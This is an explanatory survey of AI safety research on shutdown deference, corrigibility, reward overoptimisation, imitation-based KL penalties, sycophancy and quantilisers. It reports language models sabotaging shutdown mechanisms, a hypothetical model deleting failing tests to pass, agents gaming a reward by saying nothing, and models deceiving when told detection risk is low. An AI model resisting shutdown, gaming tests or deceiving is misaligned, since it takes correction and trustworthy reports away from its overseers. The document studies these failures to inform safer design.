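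*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the repair above. It describes an agent that can rewrite its prompts, code and tools, but not its underlying language model. Before the agent adopts a change, a separate rule tests it on a sample of tasks, using a fixed measure of reward. To pass, the change must gain more on tasks the agent was failing than it could lose on the rest. If the agent fails 20% of its tasks, and a change may alter the average reward on the others by up to 0.02, the possible loss is 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. The change must therefore raise the average reward on the failed tasks by more than 0.016 / 0.2 = 0.08, plus a margin for sampling error.

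Cai and colleagues prove that the guaranteed gains from successive changes add up, as long as none of the tests misjudges a change. The chances of misjudgement also add up. To keep the total risk below 5% over 1,147 changes, each test could have at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of error. However, their model assumes that an agent's performance on a task depends only on the agent and the task. It therefore excludes a successor that works well for 1,146 steps and then stops working well.

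## Deferring to human shutdown with approximate beliefs

Nobody could switch off the agents in the last section. An off switch lets people limit the harm from a machine's mistakes, but a machine that maximises expected utility may have a reason to disable it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models a machine that receives no further reward after shutting down, but still receives positive reward in states that people regard as catastrophic. If the machine simply maximises this reward, it does better by staying in a catastrophic state than by shutting down.

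In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed removing this incentive with a machine that tries to maximise a human's utility but is unsure what that utility is.

### The off-switch game

The machine is considering one act, which has utility $U$ for the human. Switching the machine off has utility 0. The machine can act at once, which has expected utility $\mathbb{E}[U]$, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows $U$, either allows the act or switches the machine off.

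A rational human allows the act exactly when $U$ is positive, so waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\ \ge\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

This holds because $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. For example, if the act is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1, acting at once is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1.5. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the act being good and some to its being bad, but the machine gains nothing by waiting if it is certain whether the act is good or bad.

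The human's choice has to depend on $U$. If the machine treated presses of the off switch as random, waiting would never be worth more than the better of the other two options. The switch also has to be the machine's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that otherwise the machine might disable the switch, learn $U$ some other way and then decide for itself.

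Even a rational human may not be worth asking if the machine has information she lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives an example in which the human knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and the machine knows which version some file-deleting code works on. Depending on what it observes, the machine can do better by not asking her.

### When the human makes mistakes

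A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is likely to choose badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. The example below assumes, more simply, that the human errs 10% of the time in either direction, whatever the stakes.

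Suppose the machine's posterior for $U$ is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. It gives a 31% credence to the act being harmful. The good outcomes contribute 1.396 to the expected utility and the bad ones take away 0.396, so acting at once is worth 1.00. Waiting for a rational human would be worth 1.40. With a human who errs 10% of the time, the machine gets 90% of the good outcomes and 10% of the bad ones:

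$$0.9\times1.396-0.1\times0.396\approx1.22$$

The machine should still wait. For normal posteriors, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a formula for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation, $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an act of utility $U$, and $\pi'$ is its slope. $C$ is the event that she overrules what the machine would have done alone. In the example she switches it off 35% of the time, and if she did so at random, the machine would lose 0.35. The first term measures the benefit that comes from her choices being related to $U$. Here it is 0.56, so deferring has an advantage of about 0.22. If she erred more than 22% of the time, the machine would do better to act at once.

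### The same machine with too little uncertainty

Now suppose the machine can't compute its posterior exactly, and uses an approximation with the right mean but a standard deviation of 0.5.

| | Exact posterior | Approximate posterior | Point estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Credence that the act is harmful | 31% | 2.3% | 0 |
| Acting at once | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
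| Waiting for the human | 1.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Human error rate above which the machine acts | 22% | 0.4% | 0 |

The machine now acts without asking, which lowers expected utility by 0.22 units when calculated with the exact posterior. Its estimate of the act's average value is correct, so a test that checked only the accuracy of such estimates would not detect the error.

With this human, the machine waits as long as its standard deviation is above about 1.16. It could therefore underestimate the correct standard deviation by 40% and still behave the same way. If its estimate is slightly below 1.16, it stops asking and the human has no say.

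The opposite error does less damage here. If the correct standard deviation were 0.5 and the machine used 2, it would wait when it should act, and lose about 0.10. With this human and a mean of 1, needless waiting can never lose more than that. Acting when it should wait loses 0.22 when the correct standard deviation is 2, and 2.7 when it is 10. Designers therefore have a reason to prefer too much uncertainty to too little, though the calculation leaves out the human's time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the true posterior's, and that strengthening its incentive to wait reduces its usefulness more when it has more acts to choose from.

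### Why common approximations understate uncertainty

Variational inference replaces a posterior $p$ that is too hard to compute with a distribution $q$ from some simpler family. It usually picks the $q$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q}{p}\right]$$

The average is over $q$, so the penalty is large if $q$ assigns probability to places where $p$ has almost none, and small if $q$ leaves out places that $p$ covers. The mean-field version also treats all the unknowns as independent, so it takes much less computation.

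Suppose an assistant has learned a traveller's tastes from her past hotel bookings, and every room she booked had both breakfast and a view. It knows fairly well what the two are worth to her together, but not how the total divides between them. In its exact posterior, each has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation $\rho$ is −0.968, because if breakfast is worth more to her, the view must be worth less. Mean-field inference can't represent this connection. For normal posteriors, the best $q$ gives each unknown a variance of

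$$\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)=4\times(1-0.9375)=0.25$$

and so a standard deviation of 0.5. This is how unsure the assistant would be about breakfast if it already knew exactly what the view was worth. If it is now considering a room with breakfast and no view, and the uncertainty about that choice comes from the value of breakfast, it makes the same error as the machine in the table.

Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2024), in *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable when an approximation treats correlated unknowns as independent. Such an approximation can get at most one of three things right: the variance of each unknown, its precision (roughly, how closely it is determined once the others are known), or the overall spread. For normal posteriors, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ gets the precisions right but understates at least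 one variance. Minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ would get the variances right, but it requires averages over the exact posterior, which the machine can't compute.

Mean-field approximation usually preserves the mean. Han and Yang (2019), in *Statistical Inference in Mean-field Variational Bayes*, show that for a broad class of models, the centre of the approximation is almost exactly the maximum-likelihood estimate. They propose a separate resampling procedure to get the uncertainty right.

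Mean-field inference can also overstate uncertainty. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that in linear models it does so, on average, for cases like those in the training data. For a room with both breakfast and a view, which is a familiar kind, the assistant's exact standard deviation is 0.50, but the approximation gives 0.71, even though it understates the uncertainty about the new kind of room.

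A designer who noticed only the first problem might shrink all the variances until those for the familiar rooms were correct. The standard deviation for breakfast alone would then fall to 0.36, even further from the correct 2. In tests on real data, Odgers and colleagues found that the best correction shrank the variances for familiar cases and often increased them for unfamiliar ones. Without such a correction, a machine with an off switch will tend to ask too often about familiar proposals and too rarely about new ones.

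### Errors that orders don't correct

In these examples the machine still gives some credence to the act being harmful. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers machines that a human's orders can't persuade. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a human values from her behaviour.

In one of Carey's examples, a safe path is worth 1. A risky path is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, so that the machine calculates 54 instead of −50. A machine with this error calculates an expected value of at least 2 for the risky path, whatever the human's orders reveal. Shutting down is worth 0, so the machine ignores her order to take the safe path and then her order to shut down. The −50 outcome happens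 5% of the time and lowers the expected utility by 2.5, which is more than the human could gain from the game.

If the programmers instead hard-code the machine to shut down when told to, the human can order it to take the safe path and shut it down if it takes the other path. This arrangement is worth 1 when the machine works and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average.

Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem. Suppose the machine has no sign error but starts out certain that the risky path is worth 2. It will treat an order to take the safe path as a mistake. This can happen even if the machine isn't certain. If it assumes that 1% of orders are random, a prior of 1 in 11,000 for the disaster is too low for one order to change its decision. An approximate method that drops improbable possibilities could easily produce a credence that low.

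Designers could try to catch such errors by making the machine follow orders for a trial period, and defer permanently if its model predicts those orders badly. Carey describes a machine that can't tell a good act from a bad one, so when the human repeatedly orders the good act, it predicts her orders perfectly and passes the trial. It then performs the bad act every time, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the good act.

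People need an off switch most when everything else has gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on a faultless prior. Carey adds that exact Bayesian reasoning about everything a person might value is intractable, so designers will have to use many approximations, each of which may introduce errors of this kind. *Human Control* (2023) gives demanding conditions under which a machine that learns values is sure to shut down when it should. For example, the human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the machine must know what the human has observed.

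### Better than a point estimate

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the machine's learning process to the model. In a signalling game, a player with private information sends the other player a message. Here the human's private information is her utility function, and her message is a list of choices between pairs of options. The machine uses the list to form a posterior over utility functions, then acts, does nothing or defers. The human makes random errors both in the list and in her final decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) had modelled an irrational human as someone who deliberately picks the worse option, which Benavoli and his colleagues consider unrealistic.

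*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) develops this work. If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes errors and the machine has no uncertainty about her utility, deferring is never optimal. If she makes errors and the machine is uncertain, whether it should defer depends on the numbers, as in the example above. A machine that outputs only its best guess will therefore never defer to a fallible human. If asking itself reduces utility, the machine won't defer to a rational human either.

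The way designers collect data can make a human look more fallible than she is. Someone with two competing aims may have no view on which of two options is better. If she has to choose anyway, she may choose differently on different days, and the machine will treat the inconsistency as error. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want people to be able to answer that two options are incomparable. In the example, a machine that estimated the human's error rate at above 22% would act without asking her, even if its posterior for $U$ were exact.

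Bayesian updating is NP-hard, but Benavoli and colleagues argue that approximations, including Laplace, variational and Monte Carlo methods, are still better than ignoring uncertainty. They simulated 1,000 humans, each of whom sent 30 error-prone choices, and compared four methods. A machine that used only the most probable utility function never deferred. The other methods were the Laplace method, which fits a normal distribution around that function; expectation propagation, which is another normal approximation; and a more accurate method based on sampling. These three led to similar decisions.

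In the example, the approximate posterior is no better than a point estimate, since both make the machine act. But it can't be worse. If an approximation has the right mean and too small a spread, the machine will wait only when it would also wait with the exact posterior, because waiting becomes more valuable as the spread grows. So the reply is correct for such approximations, but the comparison with point estimates is a weak test, since an approximation can pass it and still fail to defer in the cases that matter. The simulation also didn't include variational inference, although the reply mentions it.

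Other approximations can get the mean wrong too. Suppose an act is worth 2 with probability 99.9% and −1,000 otherwise. Acting at once is worth about 1.0, and waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time is worth 1.7. A Laplace approximation describes only the region around the most probable value, so the machine treats the act as worth about 2 and doesn't wait. A machine that draws 500 samples from the exact posterior has a 61% chance of never drawing the −1,000 outcome.

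### Giving shutdown lexical priority

So far, the machine has obeyed only when it expected obedience to be worth more than disobedience. Designers could add a bonus for obeying a shutdown order, but any fixed bonus can be too small. A bonus of 100 is enough for a machine with one task worth 10, but a machine with eleven such tasks would gain more by disobeying. An infinite bonus would leave the machine unable to compare one obedient act with another.

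Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking acts the way a dictionary ranks words. Each act gets two numbers. The first, $c$, is 1 if the act complies with the current instruction about shutting down and 0 if it doesn't, and the second, $u$, is its utility for the task. Then

$$(c,u)\succ(c',u')\quad\text{if } c>c',\ \text{ or if } c=c' \text{ and } u>u'$$

The machine's preferences violate the continuity axiom because no amount of task utility can make up for disobedience. Designers would specify the obedience score by hand and have the machine learn only the task utility. If it learned both from data that didn't record whether the human had asked for a shutdown, it would come to prefer always shutting down or never shutting down, whichever was more common in the data.

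A system may resist shutdown even when told to give it priority. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Some models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so they could continue. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is supposed to take precedence.

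If designers could build in lexical priority, obedience would depend much less on accurate beliefs. Once the human orders a shutdown, the machine in the table would comply whether its standard deviation is 2, 0.5 or 0. Carey's faulty machine would also comply, because (1, 0) ranks above (0, 54).

But the human has to give the order first, and the machine with a standard deviation of 0.5 acts before she has said anything, without disobeying her. In Benavoli and colleagues' proposal, the decision whether to ask still depends on the second number, so understated uncertainty affects it as before. A machine might also prevent the human from giving the order. In one of Carey's examples, a faulty machine that is hard-coded to obey takes a route on which the human has no chance to shut it down. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a machine planning over time might accept a loss now to manipulate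 the shutdown button later, and they leave this problem open.

The proposal also assumes no error in the first number, on the grounds that "shut down" is easy to understand. But the machine may be unsure whether a plan complies. If it ranks plans by its credence that they do, it will choose a plan at 0.9991 over one at 0.9990, however much more useful the second is, even if the difference is only sampling error. Benavoli and colleagues see this difficulty with a rule such as "do not kill", which might stop a machine from ever driving a car. They expect less trouble with shutdown, because people can prepare for it, as when a pilot is ready to take over from an autopilot. Designers could tell the machine to ignore differences below 0.001, but then it could accept a drop from 0.9990 to 0.9985, then to 0.9980, and so on, for a slightly more useful plan each time.

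Carey prefers a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system when it receives a shutdown order. Such a module could work even if the machine's prior and reward function were badly wrong. However, the rest of the machine must have no incentive to remove the module, and that depends on the same prior and reward function.

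## How errors in trained models behave under optimisation

In the last section's examples, programmers supplied the machine's prior and reward function. Developers of current AI systems mostly train models on data instead, and a trained model makes errors that nobody wrote into it. The damage from these errors depends on how hard an optimiser searches for outputs the model scores highly.

Suppose an assistant scores hotel rooms for a traveller, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If it scores the same room 100 times, with fresh randomness each time, the error in the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. But if it also gives every room with a sea view one point too many, averaging won't remove that systematic error. A search can turn random error into systematic error.

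### The optimiser's curse

Suppose all the rooms in a city are equally good, with a true value of 0, and the assistant scores each one once. The scores are right on average, but the assistant books the room with the highest score. That score will average about 1.5 among 10 rooms, 2.5 among 100 and 3.9 among 10,000, although the traveller always gets a room worth 0.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess is 0.54, and if they are three apart, it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith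 and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because a faulty simulation had given 0.22 instead of 0.54.

An ideal rational agent doesn't expect this disappointment. Its estimate for each room is already the average of the room's possible values given all the evidence, so it allows for the chance that a very high score is partly luck. Smith and Winkler's remedy imitates such an agent. If the true values have variance $\tau^2$ around an average of 0, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and both follow normal distributions, then

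$$\text{corrected estimate}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\times\text{score}$$

The assistant can estimate $\tau^2$ from the spread of all the scores, a method called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. If the scores vary no more than noise alone would make them, the rooms are probably all alike, and the correction brings every score close to 0. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), its author's paper also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a year after Smith and Winkler's.

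The correction can also change which room ranks first. Without the right correction, a search favours the options that the model knows least about. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, a familiar chain hotel scores 1.5 with a noise of 0.5, and a new kind of guesthouse scores 3 with a noise of 2. The corrected estimates are 1.2 and 0.6, so the assistant should book the chain hotel. But if it understates its uncertainty about new kinds of room, as the mean-field approximation did, and sets the guesthouse's noise to 0.5, it will calculate 2.4 for the guesthouse and book it instead.

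If the noise were fresh each time the model scored a listing, the assistant could score the winner again, and the second score would be right on average. But a trained model tends to repeat its errors, because they are in its weights. These errors may look random across thousands of listings, and a developer who tests the model on a random sample will see them cancel out, yet the error is systematic for the room that the assistant books.

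### What researchers have measured in language models

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether language models obey the probability axioms when they predict world events. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, for probabilities in sets of logically related questions. Most of the models answered 500 sets for each of ten rules. One rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1. Another, which tests conditionalisation, is that a forecast should equal the average of the forecasts the model would make after learning the answer to another question. For example, if a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 when the air pressure falls and 0.2 when it doesn't, and gives a fall in pressure a probability of 0.5, its overall probability of rain should be 0.4.

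They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker who used the model's probabilities as prices. If the model gives $p$ to an event and $q$ to its negation, this profit is

$$-2\ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

A guaranteed profit of 0.01 or more counted as a failure. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, which miss a total of 1 by 0.1, give about that much. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 miss by the same amount but give a guaranteed profit of 0.057, because the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

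The more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. For some rules, such as those about conditional probabilities, the correlation between consistency and the Brier score was above 0.9, though for other rules consistency gave little information about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve the forecasts by making them consistent. Their program asked a model several related questions and moved its answers to the prices a trader would set. The forecasts became more consistent by the rules it targeted but not by other rules, and accuracy didn't improve. In these models, consistency looks more like a sign of good forecasting than a cause of it.

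Training may do better than repairs of this kind. *Bayesian teaching enables probabilistic reasoning in large language models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026) describes a task in which a model recommends flights to a simulated user over several rounds and has to learn her preferences from her choices. Ordinary language models improved less over the rounds than Bayes' rule would allow. Qiu, Sha and colleagues then trained models to imitate the guesses of an exact Bayesian assistant, including its early wrong ones. The trained models updated better on the flight task and also on tasks outside the training data. This method needs a problem small enough for someone to calculate the exact posterior, so for larger problems designers have to hope that what the model learned on small ones carries over.

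Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or erratically. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong answer, and mostly variance if its wrong answers differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is the share of total error that comes from variance. It differs from violating the probability axioms, because a model can give the same answers on every run and still assign an event and its negation probabilities that sum to 1.1.

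Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer tasks are usually harder, so they also compared attempts at the same task. Variance's share was clearly larger in the longer attempts, although accuracy was similar.

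Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose, and this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these models grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

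Averaging reduces random error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world can rarely do this, because it usually can't repeat an action and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measurements only partly support this. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while bias gets worse. If the squared bias doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 and the variance rises from 0.05 to 0.30, error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. Their tasks also had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that bias from a wrong training objective could come to dominate. The models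 they tested are more than a year old.

Further training can also turn variance into bias. Suppose a model repairs software, and in one attempt in 1,000 it randomly deletes a failing test instead of fixing the fault. If its developers then reward it during training for code that passes all the tests, deletion will become more common until the model does it regularly.

### Searching for a high score

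Training of this kind often uses a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate a new output. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when developers optimise against such a model. Because people's ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy models on its ratings. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked its score from the large model, which they treated as the true score.

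One method was to generate $n$ answers and keep the one that the proxy scored highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more common. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used the KL divergence, the average log ratio that variational inference also uses. If $d$ is its square root, then for the best of $n$ answers the true score followed roughly

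$$d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The score rises until $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, although the proxy's score keeps rising.

The optimiser's curse alone doesn't explain the fall. If the rooms' true values and the errors in their scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring room has an average true value of 1.1 among 10 rooms, 1.8 among 100 and 2.7 among 10,000. The traveller is disappointed because the room is worse than its score, but she still gains from a longer search. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose instead that the assistant scores rooms perfectly, except that one listing in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the assistant give 10 to a room worth −10.

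| Rooms compared | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −5.1 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | −10.0 |

A test on random listings would show that the assistant overrates rooms by only 0.02 on average. The assistant is accurate enough to search through 30 rooms but far too inaccurate to search through 1,000.

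To keep reinforcement learning from changing a model too much, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to $\beta$ times the trained model's KL divergence from the original model. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one above.) *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under this penalty follows Ortega and Braun's formula for agents that give up some utility to process information, with the original model as the default. The probability of an output with reward $R$ is proportional to its original probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. Suppose all outputs earn the same reward except an exploit, which earns 10 more and has an original probability of 0.1%. The trained model uses the exploit 13% of the time with $\beta=2$ and 96% of the time with $\beta=1$. Misjudging $\beta$ by a factor of two could therefore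 produce a very different system.

### Staying close to an imitator

The penalty is meant to keep the system close to behaviour that people trust, but the original model only imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that staying close to an imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to the person it imitates.

Suppose a trusted human never takes a certain action, but an imitator, uncertain of this, gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The KL divergence from the human's policy to the imitator's is only 0.001. If an agent is penalised for diverging from the imitator, it can copy the imitator without penalty. But the KL divergence from the agent's policy to the human's is then infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action the human never would.

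Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an agent that seeks high reward while staying close to an exact Bayesian imitator of a human. The imitator uses Solomonoff's prior, so it considers every program that might be producing the human's actions.

1. For each of these programs, there is a slightly longer one that does the same thing until some unprecedented event and then switches to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
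2. Until the event happens, both programs predict the same acts, so no amount of past data can favour one over the other. Only the prior does, and if the switch adds 30 bits to the program, it favours the original by a factor of $2^{30}$.
3. When the event happens, the imitator must therefore still give the switch a probability of about one in a billion.
4. An agent that makes the switch pays a penalty of about 30 bits once. It can then follow the new policy for the rest of its life at almost no further cost.

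This is dangerous if the reward is imperfect and earning nearly all of it requires doing something people would hate, such as taking control of the reward signal. The event also has to be simple to describe, because a complicated one would add more bits. As training data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

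The failure comes from limited data, since the imitator in the theorem updates perfectly and has unlimited computation. It has never seen what the human does after the event, so it can't rule out the switch. Making a real imitator more like the ideal one would not help. Cohen and colleagues advise developers not to aim for ideal Bayesian imitation if they want a safe policy to stay close to.

Cohen and colleagues also trained agents based on Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher talking to a student. A separate program scored how positive the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. They capped each agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats per conversation. (One nat corresponds to a factor of $e$, about 2.7.) An empty reply from the student scored 0.5, and the agents learned to collect this score repeatedly by saying nothing.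 The agents used most of the permitted divergence to start the silence. Continuing it then added little divergence, because Mixtral itself tends to continue a pattern.

An allowance of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave like this. Another language model compared the conversations and chose the untrained Mixtral 85% of the time over agents with an allowance of 10 nats, and 89% of the time over those with 20. The experiment confirms that an agent with a small allowance can steer an imitator into simple behaviour that people rarely show, but not the more worrying part of the theory, in which the behaviour is simple *because* it earns the most reward.

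Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about what the human might do and gives each act the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If three hypotheses give an act probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, the imitator gives it 0. The imitator's probabilities then usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it requests help from a human. If the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never gives an act more probability than the human would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the human. The imitator requests help less often over time. Although limited computation didn't cause the failure, it is an obstacle to this remedy, because the imitator is also intractable and nobody yet knows how to approximate it well.

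### A rational agent with the wrong model

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that update and choose rationally but whose priors, unlike the perfect imitator's, leave out the true hypothesis. It uses this model to explain sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users who are wrong.

In their model, an agent can agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and the user then approves or disapproves. The agent assumes that if agreeing wins approval with probability $\theta$, correcting wins it with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent a user who usually approves of both. Suppose the user approves of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that starts by always agreeing will conclude that $\theta$ is 0.6. It then expects corrections to win approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that starts by correcting sees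 90% approval and keeps correcting.

A little experimentation doesn't free the sycophantic agent. If it agrees a fraction $\pi_S$ of the time, the value of $\theta$ that best fits its observations is

$$\theta^*=0.6\,\pi_S+(1-0.9)(1-\pi_S)$$

If it makes corrections 10% of the time, $\theta^*$ is 0.55 and it still prefers to agree. It learns that corrections work better only if it makes them more than 20% of the time.

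If the user approves of only 20% of agreements and 40% of corrections, the agent never settles. Its agreements usually fail to win approval, so it concludes that corrections must usually succeed. After trying corrections for long enough, it concludes that agreements must usually succeed instead. Honesty is the only possible long-run result when corrections win approval more than half the time and agreements less than half. An agent with a correct model would only need corrections to win approval more often than agreements.

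Exact conditionalisation and logical omniscience would not help this agent, because its calculations are already right. It resembles the version of AIXI that stayed in its room, but its prior, unlike AIXI's, doesn't include the truth.

Xu and colleagues tested the prediction on six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. In each round, the user said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree, then received a score of 0 or 1. Each run lasted 50 rounds, and the model could see its last ten choices and scores. Xu and colleagues tested 100 combinations of approval rates, running each ten times. The models were reliably honest where the theory predicted they would be. Some runs got stuck in agreement when both choices usually won approval. The models switched between choices most often when neither choice usually won approval.

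However, a model following a much simpler rule, repeating what just worked and switching after a failure, would also tend to make the same choice when approval is common and alternate when it is rare. The results therefore don't establish that the models hold the particular false belief in the theory. The models also learned only from the text in their prompts, while sycophancy in deployed systems comes largely from training that changes their weights.

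In a second experiment, the models could earn 10 by being honest, or try a deception that earned 100 if it worked and lost 100 if someone caught it. Deception pays if the risk of getting caught is below

$$\frac{100-10}{100-(-100)}=0.45$$

Xu and colleagues instructed some models to assume a risk of at most 0.1 and others to assume a risk of at least 0.9. The models told to assume a low risk kept deceiving almost every time, even as the true risk approached 1. Those told to assume a high risk almost never deceived, even when the true risk was 0. These results may reflect obedience to instructions more than how a model's own beliefs work.

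They conclude that designers should build agents that cannot form dangerously optimistic beliefs. But how pessimistic an agent has to be depends on the stakes. If a successful deception earned 10,000 instead of 100, deceiving would be worthwhile at any risk below 0.989, so an agent that assumes a risk of at least 0.9 might still deceive. Designers would have to know the stakes of every choice in advance, or make the agent so pessimistic that it also refuses many useful acts.

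### Limiting the search

Some researchers would avoid these problems by not rewarding a system for the consequences of its outputs. A more modest approach keeps the reward but limits the search. Jessica Taylor proposed one such agent, the quantiliser, in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. The announcement gives the example of a machine told to make money on the stock market, which might cause a crash because nobody told it to avoid one.

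A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of acts that are usually safe, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks these acts by its own utility function and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of them. With $q=0.01$, for example, it picks from the top 1%. No act can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so if harm is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[\text{harm}]\le\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{harm}]$$

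If a human trader's plan has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a crash, the plan chosen by a quantiliser with $q=0.001$ has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of causing one. The designer doesn't have to know which plans are dangerous or what is wrong with the utility function. No other rule with the same guarantee for every possible kind of harm can score higher on that function, because the quantiliser already gives the highest-scoring plans as much probability as the guarantee allows.

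The bound also holds for a simple approximation in which a machine draws 10,000 acts from the base distribution, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top 100. Each act it draws has at most a 1% chance of selection, so the bound for $q=0.01$ holds exactly. Choosing the best of $n$ answers is a special case with $q=1/n$.

A KL penalty gives no such guarantee for individual acts. An agent allowed 10 nats of KL divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million act to about 76%. A quantiliser with the same KL divergence from its base distribution has a $q$ of about one in 22,000, so it can raise that probability to at most 2.2%.

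A quantiliser gives up most of what a harder search could find. In the hotel example, picking from the top 10% of listings gives the traveller a room worth 1.6 on average. With the top 1%, the average falls to 1.4 because one room in ten now has the misleading phrase, and every room in the top 0.1% has it. The designer has to choose $q$ without knowing how common the bad rooms are. *When to use quantilization* argues that a quantiliser is worth using only if some acts are fairly common in the base distribution and much better than average. Otherwise, plain imitation is better. If an excellent plan occurs to only one human in a billion, a quantiliser with a good chance of finding it could also multiply the base distribution's harm by nearly a billion.

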